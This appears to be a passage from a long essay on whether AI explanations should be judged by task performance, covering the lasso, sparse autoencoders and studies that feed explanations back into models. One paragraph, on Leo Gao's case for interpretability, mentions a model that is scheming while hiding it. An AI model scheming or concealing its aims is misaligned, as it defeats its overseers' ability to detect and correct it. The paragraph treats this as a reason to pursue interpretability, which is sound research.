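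His solution is to explain the decision and leave the system opaque. He gives three examples:

- **Sepsis.** The system suggests hypotheses and tests that would reduce uncertainty about the patient. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
- **Breast cancer screening.** One radiologist and one AI system examine the same patients independently. If either suspects cancer, the patient goes to hospital for further tests.
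- **Insurance claims.** The system automatically approves claims with high enough scores. An employee examines all the others without help from the AI, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from a person.

This is close to what Article 86 requires, since it covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not the model's internal workings. It also weakens the case for explanation methods, because organisations could give people reasons without using any. But those reasons can't always be complete without an explanation of the system. A patient whom only the AI flagged can't learn why. If the sepsis system never suggests a useful test, that affects the diagnosis without appearing in the doctor's explanation, and someone has to examine the system to notice the omission.

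### Who will use it, and who answers for it?

One reader of Jessica Hullman's post suggested that explanations get wary doctors to use a tool. If so, they can improve a hospital's results even when they make the tool somewhat less accurate. Suppose doctors get 80% of cases right on their own, 90% with a black-box model, and 87% with a readable model. If they use the black box in only 40% of cases but the readable model in 90%, the hospital gets 84% of all cases right with the black box and 86.3% with the readable model.

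These numbers are invented, and explanations can also discourage doctors from using a model. Shah describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital that relied on signs such as a visit from a priest. Its predictions are accurate, and staff can use them to decide when to call the family. But doctors might distrust the model when they learn how it works, since they want to know why a patient is dying. In that case, the explanation would make an accurate tool less useful. We can measure how explanations affect uptake, and the criterion of task performance handles that effect well.

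Responsibility is harder to measure with a score. Another reader asked who is to blame when a driver's brakes fail, and how much harder that is to decide when a bank acts on a model's estimate that a loan has a 65% chance of default. Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman also discusses, think a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system. They take reliability to include expert scrutiny and proper maintenance as well as accuracy. If they are right, the doctor is responsible for choosing a reliable tool and can defend that choice without explaining the dose.

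That seems a reasonable way to decide whether to blame the doctor, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the next wrong dose. Buijsman argues that people need to know why a system failed in order to correct it. He concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers often can't do much about a fault except retrain the system on different data. They can also diagnose some mistakes without an explanation method. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's colour and shape made the cause fairly obvious.

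If the purpose of accountability is repair, researchers can test whether explanations help. They can compare developers who have explanations with developers who only look for patterns in the mistakes, and check which group fixes more faults without causing new ones. This test doesn't measure whether an explanation helps a patient who wants to know what went wrong even though it can no longer be fixed.

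Hullman's readers also raised cases in which an explanation leads someone to reject the score itself. One imagined an AI counsellor that accurately advises a student not to major in physics, because she would be more likely to regret it. The explanation is that the physics department mistreats women. After hearing this, some students might enrol out of indignation, and more of them would regret their choice. The same reader imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected a trans applicant because being trans makes their job less secure. The officer might grant the loan even if the model is right about the risk.

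Regret and default may be the wrong measures, as a defender of the criterion could argue. If the student cares about standing up to the department, a score that reflected her values would count enrolling as a success. But nobody could have written that score before she heard the explanation, and if researchers count whatever she chooses afterwards as a success, no explanation can fail. In these cases, the criterion can only test something narrower, such as whether students who hear the explanation can correctly say why the counsellor advised against physics.

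### Understanding as an aim of science

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same structure. On their account, you explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the situation. If you make the same deduction before the event, you have predicted it. If they were right, testing an explanation's predictions would test the whole explanation, which would support judging explanations by performance.

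Other philosophers found counterexamples. A falling barometer lets you predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height explains the shadow. You can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

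Asthma in the pneumonia records predicted survival without causing it, just as the barometer predicted the storm without causing it. In both cases, we can ask what would happen if someone changed something, as well as what will happen. Breaking the barometer doesn't stop the storm. Cutting the pole in half shortens its shadow, but the shadow also shortens as noon approaches, while the pole stays the same. James Woodward and other philosophers have built a theory of explanation on questions like these. Researchers can score people's answers because the answers can be wrong.

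Michael Scriven gave an example of an explanation that doesn't increase the share of correct guesses. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, but most of them never do. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, yet knowing that someone has syphilis doesn't change the best guess, which is that they won't develop it. A forecaster who gives probabilities would still do better by knowing who has syphilis, since everyone else's probability is zero. Scriven's example is therefore compatible with requiring explanations to improve performance, if performance is measured with a suitable scoring rule.

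Scientists often want their models to explain causes, so the variables that predict well may not be the ones they need. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, describes a study that follows the microbes in 500 people for two months and then classifies the people as healthy or ill. He writes that classification alone has little value here unless it fits into "a medically coherent narrative". He also expects researchers to intervene on the features that the model picks out in controlled experiments, which could still show that the explanation is wrong.

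The dispute over interpretability research is partly about how soon such tests should come. In late 2025, at about the time the DeepMind team was moving away from ambitious interpretability, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao published a defence of this approach, which aims to understand fully how neural networks work. He gives two main reasons. The first is that two theories about a model may predict the same behaviour, for example that it is honest and that it is scheming but hiding it. Someone who understood the model's mechanisms could tell which theory was true. Gao compares this to a programmer using a debugger to look inside a running program, instead of printing a few values at a time. The second is that he expects future models to differ greatly from today's, and thinks people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

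Both reasons appeal to tasks: detecting a scheming model and predicting when a method will fail. Gao therefore disagrees with the DeepMind team mainly about how long to wait for understanding to help with tasks and how much to demand in the meantime, and less about whether it should help. His argument is strongest for mechanisms that future models will share, but nobody yet knows which those are. It could also weaken task performance as a criterion, because almost any finding might help with some future task, so a promise of later gains can't distinguish good research from bad.

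Intervention tests, like the one on a model's sorting component, can make that distinction now. A correct explanation could pass every such test without improving anyone's decisions or predictions about real cases. If we count passing these tests as a performance gain, because people with the explanation can predict the results of interventions better than people without it, then the performance criterion requires little more than faithfulness. Researchers who value understanding for its own sake would have no reason to reject that criterion.

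## Does L1 regularisation support the demand for better predictions?

In 2020 a blogger whose job partly involves explainable models argued on the forum LessWrong that most efforts to explain AI are pointless. One argument was a thought experiment about a program that looks for cancerous cells in microscope images. The program relies about equally on two clusters of protein. Cluster A is a slightly better sign of cancer, with an AUC of 0.99 compared with 0.989 for cluster B, but A looks harmless and B looks ugly and dangerous. Someone who sees an explanation of the program insists that it should rely more on B. The blogger thinks it would be irrational to give up even this much accuracy for an explanation that people find more reasonable, and asks why we should accept an unknown loss of accuracy elsewhere if we refuse a loss we know is tiny here.

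One reader replied that the program is already explainable, since anyone can check that A predicts cancer slightly better than B, and that some people just find this explanation unattractive. That seems right, and it makes the thought experiment more an argument against giving in to users' tastes than against explaining models to them. Another reader suggested thinking of explainability as a form of regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in its data. The blogger partly agreed, and said explainability techniques might often help a model generalise.

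If explainability works like regularisation, a natural test is whether the model's predictions improve. The best precedent is L1 regularisation, or the lasso, which produces models that use fewer variables and often predict better. Few of the researchers who want explanations to improve performance ask that the model itself predict better, but the lasso's success might be a reason to do so.

### How the lasso works

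A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The usual way to choose the coefficients is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors on the training data. Because the data are noisy, least squares gives even irrelevant features small coefficients, which make predictions on new cases worse.

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, adds a penalty for large coefficients. It minimises

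½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼ βⱼ)² + γ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where yᵢ is the outcome in case i, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that case, βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and γ is the size of the penalty, which the modeller has to choose.

To see why some coefficients become exactly zero, suppose that the features are uncorrelated and standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and squared values that sum to 1. The first term then equals a constant plus ½ Σⱼ (βⱼ − bⱼ)², where bⱼ is the least-squares estimate for feature j. No coefficient affects the best value of any other, so we can minimise

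½ (β − b)² + γ|β|

for each feature separately. Suppose b is positive. For positive β, the slope of this expression is β − b + γ. If b is larger than γ, the slope is zero at β = b − γ, which is the minimum. If b is smaller than γ, the slope is positive for every positive β, so any increase from zero makes things worse and the minimum is at exactly zero. The same argument works for negative b with the signs reversed. The solution is

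β̂ⱼ = sign(bⱼ) × max(|bⱼ| − γ, 0),

which statisticians call soft thresholding. The lasso moves every estimate towards zero by γ, and an estimate that would cross zero stops there.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalises squared coefficients instead. With a penalty of ½γβ², the solution is b / (1 + γ), which is smaller than b but never zero unless b is. Ridge regression can improve predictions, but it doesn't shorten the list of features.

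### The best penalty for prediction can keep a false feature

Suppose a model has three features with true coefficients 3, 0 and 0. From a noisy sample, least squares estimates them as 3.0, 0.4 and −0.2. We can measure the error by summing the squared differences between the estimated and true coefficients. For uncorrelated, standardised features, this sum is also the squared error of the predictions, excluding noise that no model could predict.

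| Method | Coefficients | Features in the model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (no penalty) | 3.0, 0.4, −0.2 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.2 | 2.8, 0.2, 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.4 | 2.6, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.5 | 2.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.5, then least squares on the remaining feature | 3.0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.2 gives the lowest error. For a penalty γ up to 0.2, the error is γ² + (0.4 − γ)² + (0.2 − γ)², which falls until γ reaches 0.2. Beyond that point, shrinking the real coefficient adds more error than shrinking the false one removes.

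Selecting features can improve predictions. The lasso with a penalty of 0.2 drops one irrelevant feature, shrinks the coefficient of another, and has less than half the error of least squares. Removing the second irrelevant feature requires raising the penalty to at least 0.4, which also shrinks the real coefficient by 0.4 and doubles the error. Someone who chose the penalty that predicts best would therefore conclude that two features matter, when only one does.

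Refitting avoids this conflict because the lasso then only selects the features, and least squares estimates their coefficients. The error in the last row is zero only because the first estimate happened to be exactly right.

### More data doesn't solve the problem

Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) proved a general case of this conflict in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*. When only one of d uncorrelated features affects the outcome, the penalty with the lowest prediction error selects exactly the right model with probability 1/(2d), regardless of the sample size. With three features, that probability is one in six.

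The lasso succeeds only when least squares overestimates the real coefficient by more than the size of every false estimate. If the first estimate in the example had been 3.5, a penalty of 0.5 would have given exactly 3, 0 and 0. But noise is as likely to make that estimate too small as too large, and the estimate has only a one-in-three chance of having the largest error of the three. More data makes all three estimates more precise but doesn't change these odds.

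With several real features, the probability of selecting the right model also stays below a fixed limit less than one, however large the sample. The proof assumes that the modeller can find the penalty that truly gives the best predictions, so estimating the penalty perfectly would not remove the problem. In practice, modellers have to estimate it, usually by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train on part of the data and measure the error on the rest.

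Leng and colleagues also simulated datasets of 40, 400 and 4,000 cases, with correlations between neighbouring features of up to 0.9. The lasso selected the right model in 16% to 27% of datasets with one real and one irrelevant feature, and in 9% to 20% with two of each. More data made no clear difference. Yet the lasso's squared error was roughly a third to a half lower than that of least squares. Leng and colleagues object only to using prediction accuracy to set the penalty when the aim is to find the real features. They don't regard their results as a criticism of the lasso, since in most applications people want accurate predictions.

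They also observed that tuning for prediction tends to keep irrelevant features but seldom drops relevant ones. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018), a large simulation study, also found that standard cross-validation often gave lasso models that were too big. In these conditions, a modeller can treat the features the lasso selects as candidates and remove the weak ones afterwards. For example, Leng and colleagues suggest setting every coefficient below a threshold to zero and lowering the threshold slowly enough as the sample grows.

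Another option is to choose the penalty for a purpose other than prediction. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used the lasso to work out which variables in a network are directly related. They gave an example, with a growing number of variables, in which the best penalty for prediction almost certainly leads to the wrong network. They therefore set the penalty to limit the chance of wrongly joining separate parts of the network, and proved that this finds the right connections with enough data.

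### When no penalty works

Zhao and Yu (2006) asked when the lasso can reliably find the right features at some penalty strength. Their answer, the irrepresentable condition, is based on predicting each irrelevant feature from the real features by least squares. The condition adds up the coefficients from each prediction, reversing the sign of any that belong to a real feature with a negative effect. For the lasso to work, this total must be between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature.

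For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have equal positive effects, and an irrelevant third feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The correlations add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. A coefficient of 1 on the irrelevant feature gives roughly the same predictions as a coefficient of 0.6 on each real one. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1 for the first option and 1.2 for the second, so it includes the irrelevant feature however much data there is. With correlations of 0.4, the total is 0.8, and a suitable penalty can exclude the irrelevant feature.

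In the earlier example, the features are uncorrelated, so the total is zero and the condition holds. Any penalty from 0.4 up to 3 would have kept only the right feature, but the best penalty for prediction was 0.2. A modeller can therefore select the wrong features either because no penalty selects the right ones or because the penalty that predicts best doesn't. Genes that work together are often strongly correlated, so a genetic study may face both problems.

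### Giving up a little accuracy for a shorter model

Many statisticians use the largest penalty whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest, rather than the penalty with the lowest error. The standard error measures how uncertain the error estimate is. *Bayesian subset selection and variable importance for interpretable prediction and classification* (2021) uses this one-standard-error rule for its lasso benchmark.

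*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better Than Its Black-Box Counterparts?* (Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh, 2024) applied the lasso to data on sleep apnoea. The most accurate model explained 91% of the variation in the outcome under cross-validation. A more compact model within one standard error explained 88%.

The rule gives an analyst a reason to prefer a shorter model when there is no clear evidence that a longer one is better. That is a sensible compromise, but one standard error is only a convention. The rule increases the penalty but doesn't guarantee that the remaining features are the real ones. People who use the lasso with this rule already accept a slightly worse score in exchange for a model that is easier to read.

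### Similar predictions from different features

In *Choosing the Right Regularizer for Applied ML*, Knight and Bajaj (2026) ran 134,400 simulations on artificial data resembling the training data of eight models in use at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. They compared the lasso, ridge regression, the elastic net (which combines the two penalties), and the lasso followed by refitting. With at least 78 cases per feature, the first three predicted almost equally well.

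They differed much more in which features they kept. When features were strongly correlated and the outcome was very noisy, the lasso kept only 18% of the features that mattered, while the elastic net kept more than 80%. Refitting could give the most accurate coefficients when the lasso had selected features well, but it sometimes failed catastrophically with strongly correlated features.

Here the lasso dropped real features, the opposite of its mistake in the earlier simulations. This is probably because Leng and colleagues used a few strong features, whereas Knight and Bajaj used 64 or 128, most of them weak. Every feature mattered in half of Knight and Bajaj's simulations, and about 85% did in the other half. A method that kept every feature would therefore have scored very well, which makes the elastic net's result less impressive. The study is a good test of the lasso when nearly every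 feature matters a little, but a poor test of whether it can find a few real features among many irrelevant ones.

A model's accuracy is an especially poor guide to which features matter when the features are correlated. Suppose two sensors give identical readings of a patient's blood oxygen, and the best model multiplies the reading by 2. A model can put a coefficient of 2 on the first sensor, 2 on the second, or 1 on each, and all three make the same predictions. The lasso's penalty is the same for all three, because the coefficients' absolute values add up to 2 in each case. Ridge regression's penalty is smallest for the even split, because 1² + 1² is less than 2².

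Real features are rarely identical, so the lasso usually has a single solution, but small chance differences in the data can determine which features it keeps. If the two features were blood oxygen and breathing rate, one hospital might conclude that only oxygen matters and another that only breathing rate does, even though their models were equally accurate. *Bayesian subset selection and variable importance for interpretable prediction and classification* addresses this by collecting many sets of features that predict almost as well as the best one. An analyst can then see which features appear in most of the sets and which are interchangeable.

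Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, discusses a study in which researchers trained five kinds of model to predict people's sex from the volumes of their brain regions. Before any correction for total brain size, the models were 86% to 90% accurate, but the regions that seemed most important varied substantially between models. The researchers took this as evidence against distinct male and female types of brain. Del Giudice replies that equally accurate models often rely on different features even when the underlying pattern is stable, so the disagreement isn't evidence either way. He doesn't claim that the researchers' conclusion is false.

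### Explaining the world

Del Giudice describes the fallacy of treating a model built for prediction as an explanation of the phenomenon it predicts, without considering how the two aims conflict. He quotes Galit Shmueli's observation in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that "the 'wrong' model can sometimes predict better than the correct one".

For example, suppose a feature's true coefficient is 0.3, but the data are so noisy that the least-squares estimate is typically off by about 1, giving an average squared error of about 1. Leaving the feature out is the same as estimating its coefficient as zero, which gives a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. The model without the feature will usually predict better, even though zero is the wrong coefficient.

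Statisticians call the general strategy a "bet on sparsity". Models with few features tend to predict well even when many features have small effects, so a sparse model's accuracy is weak evidence that only a few features matter. Del Giudice points to psychologists who use versions of the lasso to draw networks of symptoms, with lines joining symptoms that seem directly related. The lasso tends to produce few lines whatever the true structure, especially in small samples, so a sparse network is not convincing evidence that the symptoms have few connections.

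The two aims don't always conflict. If only a few features matter, the lasso can both remove noise and describe the phenomenon well. But a researcher needs some reason other than the model's accuracy to think that only a few do.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that the lasso makes models more interpretable. A coefficient compares two cases that differ in one feature and match in all the model's other features, and Gelman finds it hard to interpret more than one of these comparisons in most models. Suppose a hospital's risk model includes age and heart disease. The coefficient for age compares older and younger patients with the same heart condition, so it leaves out any risk that comes from older people having more heart disease. If the lasso drops heart disease, the coefficient for age includes some of that risk. The shorter model looks simpler, but its coefficient for age measures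 something different.

Gelman still likes the lasso for fitting models with many features. One of his readers mentioned a more practical benefit: people who use a shorter model have fewer things to measure. This helps a hospital whether or not the remaining features are the true causes.

### The lasso changes the model

These results show that accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct account of the world. But explanation methods are meant to account for models, and anyone can read the coefficients that produce a lasso model's predictions. If a lasso model includes an irrelevant feature, it really does use that feature, so the coefficients are faithful to the model even when they're misleading about the world.

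The comparison with explanation methods also fails because the lasso changes the model's outputs and a SHAP chart doesn't. If we judge the chart only by the accuracy of the model it explains, even the best explanation can't pass unless someone uses it to change the model.

LIME uses the lasso too, but only on its imitation of the model, so a better penalty may improve the imitation without changing the hospital's predictions. Del Giudice warns that such imitations can misrepresent the original model for the same reasons that a lasso model can misrepresent the world. In the study of brain regions, the researchers estimated each region's importance by training further models to imitate the original five, so some of the disagreement may have come from the imitations.

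Prediction accuracy is a much fairer test for choosing between two models. Peterson and colleagues compared lasso models with neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and other black boxes on 110 datasets. Their own version of the lasso also considers combinations of features, but penalises them more heavily than single features. It came within 5% of the best method on 61.5% of the datasets with numerical outcomes, and on roughly 70% or more of those with yes-or-no outcomes. Random forests did about as well.

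This is decent evidence that readable models needn't lose much accuracy on small tables of data. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and the researchers were testing their own method. They used only datasets with at most 50 features and fewer than 10,000 cases. Their neural networks had at most five units in the hidden layer, so the study provides little evidence about large modern networks.

One of these datasets shows how an explanation can improve predictions indirectly. It has ten features, each either 0 or 1, and the outcome depends on whether the sum of five of them is even. The lasso did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, because no single feature predicts the outcome on its own. A random forest reached 0.971. Peterson and colleagues found the right five features by checking which ones the forest relied on most, and then worked out the rule. When they gave their lasso the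 sum of these features, along with nonlinear terms, it fitted the data considerably better.

The forest's importance scores were useful, but the forest's own accuracy stayed at 0.971. The gain came from people who understood the scores and built a new feature for a different model. Peterson and colleagues left this result out of their comparison because it combined the two methods. Anyone evaluating the importance scores as an explanation would have to include it, and would also have to consider whether the researchers could have found the rule as easily without the scores.

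### Sparsity in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks also use L1 penalties. A basic sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a network's activations by minimising

Σ (a − â)² + λ Σ |f|,

where a is an original activation, â is the autoencoder's version of it, f is the strength of one of the autoencoder's features, and λ is the penalty. As in the lasso, the penalty sets many features to zero and shrinks the others. Some later designs avoid the shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

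In the lasso, the penalty can improve predictions by removing noise, but in an autoencoder it usually makes the copy of the activations less accurate. Researchers use it anyway because they hope that a few active features will be easier to understand than many. If they chose λ only to make the copy as accurate as possible, they would generally choose little or no penalty. The original network's predictions don't improve either, so researchers can't use prediction accuracy to tell whether they chose the right penalty.

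Sparsity is also a guess about how networks represent things. In an online discussion of such methods, one critic accepted that the world has a lot of sparse structure, but argued that this doesn't justify an L1 penalty in particular or show which parts of a network should be sparse. A researcher who works on sparse networks replied that a guess can be imperfect and still useful. To the researcher, autoencoder features seemed closer to a network's real concepts than individual neurons are, although too much sparsity eventually does harm.

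In 2025 the researcher and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the weights are exactly zero. Like the lasso, this changes the model, so it makes sense to compare its predictions with those of an ordinary network. Useful levels of sparsity reportedly make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, so a sparse model needs far more computing to predict as well as an ordinary one. The researcher thinks these figures are too high, because the team made little effort to write efficient code, but doubts that the method will ever match the best ordinary training.

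In principle, the right restriction could make a network both easier to read and better at predicting. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that restrictions do harm only when they stop a network from finding the real structure of its data. Building that structure in might help training. The same person hoped that a readable version of GPT-3 or GPT-4 would make it obvious how to train much stronger models with less computation.

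The OpenAI researcher doubted this and expected the same effort to achieve far more if it went directly into making training efficient. The researcher would still value a readable model that needed a hundred times as much computing, because studying it could help people develop a theory of how intelligence works.

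## Do models predict better when explanations are fed back to them?

The strictest version of the performance criterion requires an explanation to make a model's predictions more accurate. Researchers have tested this by adding explanations to a model's training or input, and accuracy often improves. But in some of these experiments people supplied knowledge the model never had, and in others a meaningless explanation also produced part of the gain.

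### What could an explanation add?

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, study human-written explanations of why a case has its label. They think these can help a model by supplying facts that it can't get from its input and doesn't already store, or by specifying the task more fully. In one of their examples, the question is how many hours it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The explanation is that the towns are 400 km apart by road and a car might average 50 km/h. A model could learn from this both the distance and that the questioner means travel by car.

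A SHAP chart adds neither of these things for the model it explains. A program computes the chart from the model and the data, so it contains no outside information. The chart might still help a different model, or help the same one use its information better, but that is different from gaining new information.

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which a model could look up explanations of similar past cases. This model got more than 95% of cases right, compared with less than 65% for models without explanations. On three existing datasets with human explanations, the same method brought no improvement. They suggest that these datasets failed at least one of six conditions for success, and that large language models may already know or can work out whatever people would tell them. In earlier studies they review, models trained to write explanations along with their answers learned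 to write coherent explanations but got no better at the task.

### Penalising a model for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert correct a model's reasons during training. For each case, the expert marks features that shouldn't matter. The explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each feature changed slightly. Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus

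λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²,

where Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert marked feature d in case n and 0 otherwise, xₙ_d is the feature's value, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ is the strength of the penalty. (There is also a small ridge penalty on the network's weights.)

Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

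The gain came from human knowledge that the squares would stop being informative. No one could have learned this from the training data, and held-out images from the same source would have contained the same clue. Ross and colleagues therefore warn against choosing λ by held-out accuracy, the usual way to tune the lasso. They recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error.

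The expert's knowledge can also help when the test data are like the training data. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy without a penalty, but fewer than 100 with a penalty on everything except the corners. However, correct guidance can also lower accuracy. A penalty on the corners alone made accuracy worse until there was enough data, probably because the top-row rule, though equally valid, was harder to learn.

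*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method splits a network's output, layer by layer, into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the part that comes from everything else. The penalty pushes the group's contribution towards a value the user sets, often zero.

One test of the penalty used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the photographs of harmless lesions contained a colourful patch and none of the photographs of cancers did, so networks learned to use the patches to classify lesions. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the patched images out of the training data raised it to 0.88, so about half of this small gain did not require an explanation method.

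Rieger and colleagues also compared explanation methods on digits whose colours indicated the right answer in training and a wrong one in testing. An ordinary network got 0.2% right, and so did one trained with Ross's gradient penalty. A penalty based on contextual decomposition raised accuracy to 31.0%, where guessing would give 10%. This comparison is more informative about explanation methods than the others, because both penalties were meant to stop the network relying on colour and only one raised accuracy. Still, 31% is a poor score, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that removing the colour from the images would easily solve the problem.

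In all these experiments, the expert's explanation is an instruction. "Ignore the patch" doesn't describe what the network does at first, but the network gets closer to doing it as training goes on. The resulting accuracy depends on whether the instruction was good, and Rieger and colleagues warn that "using wrong or biased explanations will yield a wrong and biased model".

### Teaching a student with a teacher's explanations

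In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) test whether explanations help a student model learn to imitate a teacher. All students learn from examples of the teacher's outputs, and some also see which words the teacher's explanation highlights. No student gets explanations at test time, so a highlight can't give away the answer. The score is the share of new cases on which student and teacher agree.

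Training either pushed the students' attention weights towards the highlighted words or had the students predict the highlights as a second task.

Explanations from people helped the student models. With 600 film reviews, steering the models' attention towards passages that people had highlighted raised agreement about whether a review was positive from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the gain was only 2.9 points. The more of the highlighting Pruthi and colleagues removed at random, the worse the models did, which is evidence that the content of the highlights was helping. The highlights also gave the models new human knowledge, since the labels alone don't show which passages matter.

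The researchers then used a trained network as the teacher and compared seven explanation methods, each highlighting a tenth of the words. As controls, they used random words and a trivial code that highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. The table shows agreement with the teacher for two of the students, a large pretrained network whose attention the researchers steered and a simpler network that had to predict the highlights.

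| Highlights | Pretrained student, 1,000 reviews | Simpler student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Trivial code | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention weights | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Pruthi and colleagues report that the simpler student gained up to 7 points with attention weights compared with no highlights. But random words produced a gain of 4.7 points and the trivial code 6.3, so most of the improvement may come from having a second task to practise. The pretrained student's gain of 2.4 points is smaller but more convincing, because neither control helped that student.

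When the teacher is a network, this test measures how well the student matches the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher mistakes an ironic review for praise, the student scores a point by making the same mistake. The explanations contain only what the teacher has learned, so they can speed up the student's learning, but a student with enough examples may not need them. In a question-answering experiment, a network's explanations improved the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000. With 16,000 examples, the gain disappeared.

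The methods also rank differently on faithfulness tests. LIME came first on two measures that delete words and check how the teacher's output changes, but it helped most of the student models only a little. Pruthi and colleagues think the deletion measures favour LIME because it learns from texts with deleted words. They also tried the training on 30 crowdworkers. Those shown random highlights agreed with the teacher most often (75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention weights and 68% for LIME), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

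### Keywords in a prompt

Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, put feature attributions into a language model's prompt. Their method, AMPLIFY, has four steps:

1. Choose a small model, usually GPT-2 with extra training on the task.
2. Collect labelled practice questions that the large model gets wrong, and keep those on which the small model is most confidently wrong.
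3. Find the five words in each question that most favour the correct answer, according to an attribution method applied to the small model.
4. Put these questions in the large model's prompt, each with its correct answer and a sentence calling the five words important clues.

They compared this with prompts that contained only example questions and answers, and with chain-of-thought prompts, in which people also write out the reasoning for each example and the model then reasons in writing before it answers. These are the results for GPT-3.5, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

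| Task | Answers only | Chain of thought | AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising sarcasm | 75.0% | 69.4% | 91.6% |
| Judging what caused an event | 57.8% | 63.1% | 76.3% |
| Recognising comic changes to names | 69.6% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Telling valid arguments from fallacies | 51.4% | 54.6% | 59.9% |
| Classifying translation errors | 43.2% | 54.7% | 60.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.9% |

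AMPLIFY did best on every task, but some of its gains are less certain than they look. The sarcasm scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 36. If the test had only 36 questions, the rise from 75.0% to 91.6% came from six more correct answers.

The comparison also changes more than the explanations. AMPLIFY's prompts contain questions known to be difficult for the large model, along with the correct answers, and the small model has extra training on the task. Any of these could help without the keywords. To attribute the improvement to the keywords, we would need to compare prompts that have the same questions and answers but name different words as clues.

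Even if the keywords cause all of the improvement in GPT-3.5's answers, they describe GPT-2. Krishna and colleagues chose the smaller model because attributions for GPT-3.5 would take a lot of computation or, without access to its internals, be impossible to compute. The improvement therefore can't show that anyone has correctly explained GPT-3.5. It could show that the keywords are useful clues to the answer, which is a fact about the questions.

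### Rules that a model rewrites until they work

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) argues that explanation and accuracy seem to conflict only because researchers pursue them separately, and that a model can predict better by explaining itself.

In Li's method, a language model reads labelled cases and writes rules for predicting the outcome. A second copy uses the rules to make predictions, and a third revises the rules based on the mistakes. Li repeats the process with differently worded prompts, hiding a random fifth of the features in each round, and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

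One test was to predict whether users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, would click on a live stream. The first set of rules predicted clicks mainly from users with expensive phones, and got 66.8% of a validation sample right. The first revision dropped the condition about phones and relied on how often the user had clicked before, which raised accuracy to 74.7%. Li reports these results on the full test set, in which half the cases were clicks:

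| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, one pass | 65.0% |
| Repeated training with irrelevant text as the explanation | 71.1% |
| Repeated training with real explanations but no revision step | 75.1% |
| Best specialised click-prediction model | 76.1% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

Li concludes that faithful explanations produce the gain. Irrelevant text is a good control, and the real explanations beat it by 6 points. But scores with irrelevant text were already 6.1 points higher than with the language model alone, so about half of the total improvement didn't need a real explanation. The control also can't separate true rules from merely predictive ones, since irrelevant text is neither.

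Explanations alone didn't improve accuracy. When predicting which customers would leave a bank, the language model got 90.3% right without explanations, 83.8% with explanations but no revision step, 73.6% with a single pass through all the steps, and 92.1% with the full method. The gain depended on rewriting the rules in response to mistakes on labelled cases, and people added no new knowledge about bank customers. The rules are therefore fitted to data, much like the coefficients of a lasso model, so accuracy is a fair test of them as a predictor.

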